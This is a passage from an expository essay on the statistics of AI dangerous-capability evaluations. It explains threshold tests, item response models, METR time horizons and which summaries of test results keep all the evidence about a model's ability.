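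Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10%, the evaluators make 50 attempts, and they accept a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The cut-off is then ten successes, which gives a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%, because a cut-off of nine would raise it to 5.8%. Using the full 5% would require the evaluators to decide at random when a model has exactly nine successes, which would be hard to defend in a safety decision. With a cut-off of ten, the test detects a model with a 20% success rate 56% of the time and a model with a 30% success rate 96% of the time. No other test based on the marks detects either model more often at the same false-alarm rate.

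*Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) applies a test of this kind to vaccinations, treating them as independent trials and counting side effects. It replaces a uniformly most powerful test on a fixed sample with a sequential test that stops once the number of side effects passes the limit. The two tests are equally powerful because further vaccinations could not have reversed the finding. An evaluator whose threshold is ten successes can likewise stop at the tenth.

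The theorem doesn't apply if different comparisons rank the data differently. In the earlier example with failures, partial successes and full successes, this could happen if one model had four partial successes and no full ones in ten attempts, while another had three full successes and no partial ones.

| Result of ten attempts | Middle ability against low | High ability against low |
|---|---|---|
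| Four partial successes | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| Three full successes | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The first result is stronger evidence than the second for middle ability over low, but weaker evidence for high ability over low. No single ranking of the results is best for detecting both middle and high ability, so evaluators have to decide which they care more about detecting.

### Why Bayesian readers need the whole likelihood function

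A reader can carry out the test above knowing only whether there were at least ten successes. A Bayesian reader needs more information than that to average the likelihood over the success rates on each side of the threshold.

Suppose the result is 6 successes out of 50 and the threshold is again 10%. One reader initially considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, and another considers every rate from 0% to 20% equally plausible.

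| Reader's initial range | Prior probability of at least 10% | Posterior probability | Likelihood ratio for "at least 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 90% | 75% | 0.34 |
| 0% to 20% | 50% | 73% | 2.7 |

The same result, six successes in fifty, lowers the first reader's probability that the rate is at least 10% and raises the second's. The first reader allowed for rates such as 60%, which make this result almost impossible, so the average likelihood above the threshold is low. The second reader had already excluded such rates. The likelihood at exactly 10% is the same for both readers, so it is not enough for either to reach a conclusion.

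Both can do the calculation from "6 of 50", because these numbers determine the likelihood, p⁶(1 − p)⁴⁴ up to a constant factor, at every value of p. If a statistical model has no such short summary, a developer could instead publish the likelihood, up to a constant factor, at closely spaced parameter values across the whole range.

### Showing that a capability is absent

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test of whether k successes in n independent trials are enough to conclude that the true success rate is below a chosen safety threshold p₀. The Karlin–Rubin theorem applies in this direction too, with a small number of successes as the evidence. The error to limit is now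 a miss, which means concluding that the rate is below p₀ when it is not.

The exact test computes the probability of k or fewer successes at the rate p₀, and finds the capability absent if this is small enough, say at most 5%. With no successes in 50 attempts, the probability is (1 − p₀)⁵⁰. It equals 5% when

p₀ = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

So the evaluators can conclude, at the 95% confidence level, that the success rate is below about 5.8%, but not that it is zero. If one of the attempts had succeeded, the upper bound would have been 9.1%.

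How reassuring 5.8% is depends on how many times an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators need 299 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which give the chance that a test will support a negative claim at each true success rate. Suppose the claim is that the model's success rate is below 5%, and the actual rate is 1%, so the claim is true.

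| Attempts | Most successes allowed | Chance of supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none is few enough | 0% |
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Fifty attempts can never support this claim, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all of them 7.7% of the time. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to have a good chance of establishing that the capabilities were absent at those thresholds, though the models may still have lacked them.

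Evaluators can save attempts by checking the evidence as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when it becomes large or small enough. To compare a 1% success rate with a 5% rate, each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. If the evaluators declare the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20, they can do so after 73 attempts for a model that always fails, compared with 124 in the last row of the table. A single success cancels about 39 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving of up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent.

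A report of a sequential test should also state the stopping rule. The numbers of successes and attempts preserve the likelihood ratios whatever the rule was, but the exact test also uses the probabilities of results that did not occur, and these depend on the rule. For a result of 1 success in 50 attempts, the upper bound is 9.1%, as above, if the evaluators planned 50 attempts, but 5.9% if they planned to continue until the first success.

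Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of missing one. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold rate, and each test has a 5% chance of missing its capability, independent tests will miss at least one 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore include two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten gets 0.5%. Fifty failures in a row then show only that a success rate is below about 10%, and evaluators need 89 to restore the bound of 5.8%. The less strict Simes correction ranks the tests by the strength of their evidence and applies a limit of 0.5% to the strongest result, 1% to the next, and so on up to 5% for the weakest.

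## Right-or-wrong test batteries: which totals are sufficient

The number of successes was sufficient for fifty attempts at one task because every attempt had the same chance of success. A test battery contains many questions or tasks, called *items*, and some are much harder than others. Evaluators usually add up the marks anyway. Whether the total is still sufficient depends on how the chance of passing each item changes with ability.

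### Why sums are sufficient

An *exponential family* is a class of distributions whose probabilities can take the form

f(x; θ) = h(x) × exp[η(θ) T(x) − A(θ)].

Here T(x) is a statistic of one observation, η(θ) is a function of the parameter called the *natural parameter*, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single pass/fail mark belongs to such a family. If x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its probability is

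p^x (1 − p)^(1 − x) = exp[x log(p/(1 − p)) + log(1 − p)].

So T(x) is the mark itself, and the natural parameter is the logarithm of the odds of passing, or *log-odds*.

The probability of n independent observations is the product of their probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which gives

[h(x₁) × … × h(xₙ)] × exp[η(θ) ΣT(xᵢ) − nA(θ)].

The exponential depends on the data only through ΣT(xᵢ), so it can serve as g in the factorisation criterion, with the product in front as h. The sum is therefore sufficient, and it is a single number however many observations there are. If the family has several natural parameters, the report needs one sum for each. For example, a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread needs the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares.

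The observations don't all need the same distribution. Suppose that the log-odds of passing item i are aᵢθ + cᵢ, where aᵢ and cᵢ are known numbers and θ is the tested model's ability. The probability of a set of marks is then

exp[θ Σaᵢxᵢ − A(θ)] × exp[Σcᵢxᵢ],

where A(θ) is the sum of log(1 + exp(aᵢθ + cᵢ)) over the items. The second factor does not involve ability, so Σaᵢxᵢ is sufficient. Each mark counts in proportion to aᵢ, the rate at which the log-odds of passing that item rise with ability.

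### Items that differ only in difficulty

An *item response model*, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives the probability that a test-taker of a given ability passes each item. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds of passing item i are θ − bᵢ, where θ is the test-taker's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. All the aᵢ are then 1, so the number of correct answers is sufficient for ability, even though the items differ in difficulty.

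This may seem wrong, because solving a hard item looks more impressive than solving an easy one. But a model that solved only the hard item must also have failed the easy one. Take two items with difficulties 0 and 2, and compare an ability of 1 with an ability of 0:

| Result | Likelihood ratio from the easier item | Likelihood ratio from the harder item | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved only the easier item | 1.46 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
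| Solved only the harder item | 0.54 | 2.26 | 1.21 |

The success on the harder item is stronger evidence of ability than the success on the easier one, but the failure on the easier item exactly cancels the difference. The first result is about 7.4 times as probable as the second at every ability level, so this factor belongs in h.

The Rasch model requires a change in difficulty to multiply the odds of success by the same factor at every ability level. In the earlier example of fifty attempts, better tools doubled the success rate halfway through, so the total was not sufficient. If the tools had doubled the odds instead, success rates of 5% and 20% would have risen to 9.5% and 33%. Six successes would then have favoured the lower ability by about 13 to 1, regardless of when they occurred.

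To calculate such a ratio, the reader needs the item difficulties as well as the total, because A(θ) depends on them. If the difficulties are unknown, evaluators can estimate them by giving the same battery to several AI models. The exponent then contains each model's ability multiplied by its number of correct answers, and each item's difficulty multiplied by the number of models that solved it. These two sets of totals are sufficient for all the abilities and difficulties together. For 30 models and 1,000 items, they reduce 30,000 marks to 1,030 totals.

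The same theory covers repeated attempts at an item if the attempts are independent. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fits a statistical model of this kind to AI test results, treating the number of correct responses each AI model gives to each item as binomial. It also checks whether the results agree with the ordering that the statistical model implies, in which more able AI models do better on every item.

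### Items that discriminate differently

The chance of success rises steeply with ability on some items and hardly changes on others, perhaps because those questions are ambiguous or also test something else. The *two-parameter logistic model*, or 2PL, allows for this by giving each item a *discrimination* aᵢ as well as a difficulty bᵢ. The log-odds of success are aᵢ(θ − bᵢ), so the sufficient statistic is the weighted total Σaᵢxᵢ.

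Suppose that a battery has three items with discriminations 0.5, 1 and 2, all of difficulty 0. This table compares an ability of 1 with an ability of 0:

| Items solved | Number correct | Weighted total | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item with discrimination 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Only the item with discrimination 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Only the item with discrimination 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.72 |
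| The items with discriminations 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

The model got one answer right in each of the first three rows, but the likelihood ratio in the third row is about 4.5 times (e^1.5) the ratio in the first. A reader who gave the higher ability a 50% chance beforehand would give it 14% after the first result and 42% after the third. Changing the item difficulties would multiply all the ratios by the same number, so the factor of 4.5 would stay the same. The plain total can also put results in the wrong order. The model in the last row solved twice as many items as the model in the row above, but its results are weaker evidence of the higher ability.

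The weighted total is minimal sufficient, because two sets of marks have proportional likelihoods only if their weighted totals match. But it may not shorten the data much. The eight possible sets of marks in this example have eight different weighted totals, so anyone who knows the weights can work out from the total which items the model solved. A battery of 100 items has 101 possible plain totals but can have up to about 10³⁰ weighted totals, one for each set of marks.

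A larger weighted total is always stronger evidence of higher ability, so the Karlin–Rubin theorem applies, and the best test for a threshold is a cut-off on the weighted total. With the threshold at ability 0, the rule "at least two correct" has a false-alarm rate of 50% and detects a model of ability 1 about 85% of the time. The rule "a weighted total of at least 2" has the same false-alarm rate but detects that model 88% of the time. It is equivalent to checking only whether the model solved the third item.

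Dangerous-capability items appear to differ in discrimination. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks and rejected the Rasch model because the items varied so much in how sharply they separated the tested models. The variation was greatest on the biology section of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also estimates a separate discrimination for each item, across eight safety benchmarks. Accounting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions requires a further parameter, which neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL includes.

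### When evaluators have to estimate the weights

The weighted total is sufficient only if the discriminations are known, but in practice evaluators estimate them from the results of other AI models. If an estimate is wrong, results that provide different evidence can have the same total. Suppose the evaluators in the three-item example estimate the third discrimination as 1.5 instead of 2. Solving only the third item then gives a total of 1.5, the same as solving only the first two. The true likelihood ratios are 0.72 and 0.43 respectively, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which applies.

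If the discriminations are unknown parameters, the exponent contains a separate unknown coefficient for each mark. No total is then sufficient for ability and discriminations together, so the report has to give the mark on every item. The list of marks need not be long, and a developer can publish it without revealing the questions. Readers can then recalculate the weighted total when better estimates of the discriminations become available.

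Psychologists can estimate an item's discrimination from the thousands of people who take a human exam. AI evaluations usually have many items but few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the consequences by simulation so they could compare the estimates with the true values. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated results under three item response models, and applied four estimation methods, across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable results for individual items and unreliable model rankings when few models were tested or their abilities were not normally distributed.

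Both problems are likely in dangerous-capability testing. Only a few developers make models near the thresholds, and a set that also includes older models may fall into separate clusters of ability. For the WMDP biology test, Spagliardi and colleagues had 1,273 items and only 29 models.

Testing the same models more does not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce the noise in its results but does not create another independent test-taker. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the ability estimates but generally did little for the item parameters, which improved when more models took the test.

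The choice of software can also change the weights. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared two ways of fitting the same item response models to 53 sets of benchmark results. The two methods' difficulty estimates for the one-parameter model had an average correlation of 0.93, but their discrimination estimates for the 2PL had an average correlation of only 0.13, because one method pushed the discriminations towards zero. A report that gives only a weighted total therefore depends on a technical choice that readers may not know about.

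### What an average assumes

Most AI evaluations avoid estimating weights by reporting the plain average, as Anthropic did with the mean score of 0.58 on the virology test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace this practice to *classical test theory*, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. They argue that evaluations should state their theory of capability, and that averaging assumes all questions are equally informative about capability. They note that under an item response model, two AI models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities if they miss items with different discriminations, as in the first three rows of the table above.

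"Equally informative" has to mean equal discrimination here if the test is whether the average keeps the evidence. A common measure of how much an item helps to estimate ability is its *Fisher information*, which in the 2PL is

aᵢ² Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the chance of passing the item. At equal discrimination, an item that the model passes 95% of the time has only about a fifth of the information of one it passes half the time. Under the Rasch model, though, both marks still have equal weight in the sufficient total. An evaluator who wants to save money should drop the item that is too easy, but an evaluator who has already run both can simply add the marks.

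To interpret the average, the reader also needs to know which items the model attempted. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of one system with an ability of 2, tested only on items of difficulty 1, and another with an ability of −0.5, tested only on items of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability exceeds the difficulty of its items by 1, so with a discrimination of 1 both pass about 73% of the time, even though their abilities differ by 2.5.

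Kang simulated this problem by generating test results from the 2PL, then ranked the systems by their average scores and by the abilities estimated with a fitted 2PL. One simulation was modelled on GLUE, a set of language tests. In it, 12 AI models took all 8 tasks with 500 trials each, and both methods ranked them perfectly. Another simulation covered 8 cybersecurity products and 6 types of attack, but a third of the pairings were missing, and some products faced mostly easy attacks or mostly hard ones. The ranking by average score then had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the 2PL ranking was still perfect.

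Kang also varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty across 150 conditions. When the missing results depended on difficulty, the correlation for averages fell as low as 0.24, while the 2PL's never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for averages was 0.77. As Kang acknowledges, these simulations favour the 2PL because the data came from that model. They show that averages can fail badly if the 2PL is correct, but not how well the 2PL would do on real test results.

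A developer that gives every model the full battery avoids the worst of this problem. On all six benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.97 between models' ranking by 2PL ability and their ranking by average score. But an average can rank models correctly and still misstate the strength of the evidence about each one. In Kang's complete simulation, the average ranked models perfectly even though the items differed in discrimination, because the expected average rises with ability and each model had 4,000 trials. A threshold decision concerns a single model, often with far fewer trials, and so depends on the likelihood ratio.

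Item response models can also separate models whose averages are nearly the same. On one benchmark of 1,000 attempts to provoke harmful responses, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied had safety scores above 0.95. The estimated abilities of those 67 models, which here measure how safely a model responds, ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The differences at the top deserve some caution because a model that scores 0.999 gave only one unsafe response. Its ability estimate depends heavily on which item drew that response and on that item's estimated parameters.

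### Time horizons

METR summarises its test results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Time horizons are relevant to thresholds for AI research and development, which concern how much of a researcher's work a model can do unaided. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' capabilities in this area are also getting harder to measure.

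A METR post of March 2026 gives the statistical model. The log-odds that an AI model with 50% horizon h succeeds at a task of length t are

β(log h − log t),

where the slope β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This resembles the 2PL, except that human completion times supply the difficulties, and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. Statisticians call it *logistic regression* of success on log task length.

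Write x for the log length of the task in each attempt, y for the mark, and α for β log h. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood is

exp[α Σy − β Σxy − A(α, β)].

There are two unknown parameters, so the sufficient statistic is a pair of sums: the number of successes, Σy, and the sum of log task lengths over the successful attempts, Σxy.

METR also reports 80% horizons, which equal h × (1/4)^(1/β). The two horizons together determine β and h, and hence α. With the list of task lengths and numbers of attempts, a reader can then calculate the fitted chance of success, p̂, for every attempt. The maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

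Σy = Σp̂ and Σxy = Σxp̂,

so the reader can recover both sums. The two horizons and the task list are therefore sufficient under this statistical model. A third horizon, say at 20%, would add nothing, because the same two parameters determine it.

The 50% horizon alone is not sufficient. Suppose that two AI models each make ten attempts at tasks of three lengths:

| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
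|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| Second model | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |

One hypothesis is that the success rates are 90%, 50% and 10%, and another is that they are 70%, 50% and 30%. The first model's results favour the first hypothesis by about 10 to 1, while the second model's results favour the other by about 22 to 1. The difference could matter for a threshold about long tasks, because the fitted curves give the first model a 1.2% chance of success on a 16-hour task and the second a 15.5% chance.

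If the slope were already known, the 50% horizon would be enough. The log-odds would then have the Rasch form, an unknown ability minus a known difficulty, and the number of successes would be sufficient. This is a realistic possibility, because METR found that, of the curves it compared, a version with one slope shared by all AI models best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The evaluators would still have to estimate that slope from other models' results.

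Recovering the two sums from the fitted parameters also requires that a maximum-likelihood fit exist. If a model solves every task up to one hour long and fails every longer one, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope gets steeper, and no pair of parameters maximises it. The two sums are still sufficient, but the report has to give them directly.

### How METR's procedure departs from the simple model

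METR's actual procedure, as the March post describes it, is more complicated. Its suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempted each task eight times. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's contribution to the log-likelihood by the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4. The fit then depends on weighted versions of the two sums, and a reader can recover only those weighted sums from the horizons.

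These weighted sums are not sufficient under the simple logistic model. Suppose one AI model always solves a task that is the only one in its family and always fails four tasks of the same length in a family of 16, while another model does the reverse. If their other results are identical, the two models get the same horizons, although the second has solved three more tasks. METR's formula also uses the success rate on each task, so four attempts at one task can count as much as eight at another. METR found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%, but a small change in an estimate doesn't guarantee a small change in a likelihood ratio.

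Until 3 March 2026, the procedure also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Such penalties, a form of *regularisation*, are meant to prevent extreme estimates, but METR concluded that this one was a mistake. It made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. With the penalty, Σxy does not equal Σxp̂. A reader who knows the exact penalty can correct for the difference, but applying the ordinary equations to an old pair of horizons gives the wrong sum. METR's code still contains the penalty, but it is now too weak to have any practical effect.

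The fitted curve can also make better results look worse. In the March post, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The logistic curve gives a capable model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallow, which raises the 50% horizon. If a developer sets a threshold on the 50% horizon alone, a model could therefore fall below it by doing better on easy tasks.

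Both horizons depend on log task length being the right measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. If that curve is right, the second sufficient sum should add up the curve's difficulty values for the solved tasks instead of their log lengths. A reader cannot calculate that sum from Σxy and needs the number of successes on each task.

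The human times are uncertain too. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the original analysis treats them as exactly known, and allowing for their uncertainty widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A reader with the results for each task could substitute better times and refit the curve.

A report has to include the task list with the horizons because the list changes too. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Costa (2026) compared the old and new horizons of seven AI models in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Doubling the old horizon corresponded to multiplying the new one by about 2.3, though the estimate is rough with so few models. Readers therefore can't convert old horizons to the new scale by multiplying them all by one number.

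The simple likelihood also treats every attempt as independent, but tasks in the same family may require the same skill, so a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts. These intervals depend on how the successes were distributed among the families, so a reader with only the horizons and the task list cannot reproduce them.

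Repeated attempts at one task can also be correlated, because some tasks suit a particular AI model better than their length suggests. One of METR's alternative curves allows for this by letting each task's success rate vary around the predicted rate. There, the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 0.1, so eight attempts estimate the predicted rate about as precisely as 4.7 independent ones. Eight successes on one task are then weaker evidence than one success on each of eight tasks of the same length, though both add the same amounts to Σy and Σxy.

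## Outcomes for which totals and averages are not enough

A total keeps all the evidence about ability in the Rasch model, and a weighted total does so in the 2PL, because both models give the marks probabilities of exponential form. The *Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem* shows that, under the conditions below, repeated measurements have a sufficient summary of fixed length only if their distributions form an exponential family. Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, according to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). E. J. G. Pitman and B. O. Koopman followed about a year later, Koopman with *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936).

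### What the theorem requires

The theorem concerns n independent observations from the same distribution. Each observation is a number that can vary continuously, and its *support* (the range of values it can take) must not depend on the parameter. For such samples, *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (Gayen and Kumar, 2022) states that, under certain regularity conditions, a set of sufficient statistics whose number does not grow with n exists if and only if the distributions form an exponential family.

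Two observations and a one-number report are enough to show why. Fix a reference value θ₀ and write

λ_θ(x) = log f(x; θ) − log f(x; θ₀),

which is the log likelihood ratio from a single observation. A sufficient report has to determine λ_θ(x₁) + λ_θ(x₂) for every θ. The pairs (x₁, x₂) that share a report form a curve in the plane, so this sum must stay constant along the curve, for θ₁ and for θ₂ alike. A small step along the curve then gives, wherever the derivatives exist and are not zero,

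λ′_θ₁(x₁) / λ′_θ₁(x₂) = λ′_θ₂(x₁) / λ′_θ₂(x₂).

Rearranging, the ratio λ′_θ₂(x) / λ′_θ₁(x) has the same value at x₁ as at x₂. Since this holds for any two points, the ratio is a constant, and λ_θ₂ is a multiple of λ_θ₁ plus another constant. If we call λ_θ₁ by the name T, every log-density in the family has the form

log f(x; θ) = log f(x; θ₀) + η(θ)T(x) − A(θ),

which is the exponential form.

Saying that a report contains "one number" means very little without some smoothness condition. Interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which a reader can recover both, and the same method can pack any number of measurements into a single number. Pitman and Koopman assumed densities that are differentiable in both the data and the parameter, as *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*,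 instead required the summary to be *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in the data changes the summary by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Interleaving fails this condition because a small change in the data can make the summary jump.

### Pass/fail marks from identical attempts

It is easy to misread the theorem as saying that short reports fail whenever a statistical model is more complicated than a textbook one. But if every attempt has the same finite list of possible outcomes, with probabilities q₁(θ), …, q_m(θ), then a set of attempts has probability

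q₁(θ)^n₁ × … × q_m(θ)^n_m,

where n₁, …, n_m count how often each outcome occurred. The counts are sufficient however strangely the probabilities depend on ability. For pass/fail marks they come down to the number of passes and the number of attempts. This is still true if some passes are lucky guesses or grading errors, provided that every attempt is equally exposed to them.

The theorem is therefore useful in practice for outcomes with very many possible values, not for repeated attempts at one pass/fail task. For example, completion times recorded to the nearest minute, with an eight-hour limit, have about 480 possible values. The counts of how often each time occurred are sufficient, but with 50 attempts, a table of 480 counts is longer than the list of 50 times.

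Transcripts can be any length, so there are infinitely but countably many possible outcomes. *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) covers this case, assuming that every outcome has nonzero probability at every parameter value. Outside the exponential families, there is an infinite collection of data sets within which all the observations, except for their order, can be recovered from any sufficient summary.

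The theorem also does not directly apply to a battery of different items, because their marks do not have the same distribution, so we have to look at the likelihood itself.

### Lucky guesses

On a question with four options, an AI model that knows nothing can still be right a quarter of the time. The *three-parameter logistic model*, or 3PL, allows for this by adding a floor c to the 2PL. The probability of a correct answer is

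P = c + (1 − c)F, where F = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In the usual reading, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, the test-taker knows the answer with probability F and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right. The odds of a correct answer are then

(c + exp(a(θ − b))) / (1 − c).

Without a floor, the logarithm of these odds is a(θ − b), a straight line in ability whose slope, a, is the item's fixed weight. A floor bends the line into a curve that is flat at low ability and steepens towards a slope of a.

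This example compares an ability of 1 with an ability of 0 on two items, one easy (difficulty −2) and one hard (difficulty 2), each with a floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1.

| Item | Likelihood ratio if correct | Likelihood ratio if wrong | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.06 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| Hard | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The last column shows how much more a right answer favors the higher ability than a wrong answer does. Without guessing, both entries would be 2.7. The guessing floor lowers the figure for the hard item to 1.6, because many of the correct answers at these abilities are guesses.

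The logarithms of the last column, 0.98 and 0.47, are the right weights for comparing these two abilities. For an ability of 2 against an ability of 1, however, they are 0.99 and 0.70. Fixed weights therefore work for one pair of abilities but not for all pairs. A battery of ten easy and ten hard items shows the effect:

| Correct answers | Likelihood ratio, ability 1 against 0 | Likelihood ratio, ability 2 against 1 |
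|---|---|---|
| 10 easy, 2 hard | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 8 easy, 6 hard | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The first result is slightly stronger evidence than the second for an ability of 1 over 0, but much weaker evidence for an ability of 2 over 1. No single total can rank the two results correctly for both comparisons.

The original treatment of this model, *Some Latent Trait Models* (Birnbaum, 1968), distinguishes the "uniformly best weights" of the 2PL from the "locally best weights" of the 3PL. The local weight of an item is

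a × exp(a(θ − b)) / (c + exp(a(θ − b))).

In the know-or-guess reading, the fraction is the probability that a correct answer was known rather than guessed. For the hard item above, it is 0.35 at an ability of 0, 0.60 at 1 and 0.80 at 2. If an evaluator chooses weights that suit the ability at a threshold, the weighted total will be nearly as good as the full set of marks for abilities close to that threshold. The evaluator will need new weights if the threshold later moves.

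If a test has two kinds of item, the number of correct answers of each kind is sufficient. But if all the items share a floor and a discrimination and each has a different difficulty, no two different sets of marks have proportional likelihoods. The minimal sufficient report is then the mark on every item, even when the evaluators know every item's parameters exactly.

The floor is hard to determine. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it at one over the number of options. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) first did the same, using 1/2 or 1/4 to fit the answers of 114 AI models. They then let each item have its own floor. They note that the floor can be lower than the chance rate if the models systematically favor a wrong option. The same happens in human exams.

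Estimating each item's floor from data requires test-takers who know almost nothing and get the item wrong, and an easy item may have hardly any. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives an example from a closely related statistical model, in which 92.4% of people answered a five-option item correctly. With no prior preference for any value, the estimated floor was 0.82, which would mean that people who knew nothing had an 82% chance of answering correctly. Adding items does not help, since each has its own floor to estimate. The estimates improve only with more test-takers, and few AI models are available to test.

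Land and Bikel also added a ceiling, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the expected answer. A ceiling close to the floor often means that the answer key is wrong. They ranked items by whether stronger models became less likely to match the key, and 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled according to reference labels compiled by another AI model. A "correct" mark on such an item is evidence of *lower* ability, but a plain total counts it as a success. To remove the faulty items, a reader needs the mark on each item as well as the total.

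### Completion times and costs

Evaluators also record how long each attempt took and what it cost. These figures matter most for thresholds that depend on cost, such as Anthropic's for automated research. Times and costs are usually very uneven. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, one system took 112.8 minutes per task on average, but its median was 54.9 minutes and a tenth of its tasks took more than 272.2 minutes. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measured the *tokens* (fragments of text) that AI agents processed, and found that the mean was above the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, software and benchmark. In one configuration, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total.

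A short report can preserve the evidence even when the times have a long tail. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution, the times are *log-normal*, and the sum of the log times and the sum of their squares are sufficient. The FrontierChallenge figures roughly fit this model. A log-normal distribution with the mean and median just given would have its 90th percentile at about 256 minutes, compared with the 272 observed. For another system in the same study, with a mean of 28.4 minutes and a median of 16.9, the predicted 90th percentile is 62 minutes and the observed value is 71.9. Real tails may be a little heavier than log-normal ones. Even if the times were exactly log-normal, the sample mean and median would not be sufficient, because a reader cannot recover the two sums from them.

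With other distributions, nothing shorter than the sorted list will do. One is the *Laplace* distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides. If its centre is θ and its scale is 1, the log-likelihood of a sample is, apart from a constant,

−(|x₁ − θ| + … + |xₙ − θ|).

This function of θ is piecewise linear, with a kink at every observation. Two samples have proportional likelihoods only if their kinks coincide, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted sample. For the Cauchy distribution, one divided by the likelihood is a polynomial in θ whose roots determine every observation, so again only the order of the observations can be discarded.

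The loss can be large even when several familiar summaries agree. Suppose the natural logarithms of completion times in minutes have a Laplace distribution, and the question is whether its centre is 3 (a typical time of 20 minutes) or 2 (about 7 minutes). Here are two sets of five attempts:

| Log times | Times in minutes | Likelihood ratio for 20 minutes against 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 2.7 |
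| 0.1, 2.9, 3, 3.1, 5.9 | 1, 18, 20, 22, 365 | 16 |

Both sets of log times have a mean of 3, a median of 3 and an average distance of 1.2 from the centre. The second set is much stronger evidence because three of its times lie close to 20 minutes. A reader with only these three summaries could not tell the sets apart.

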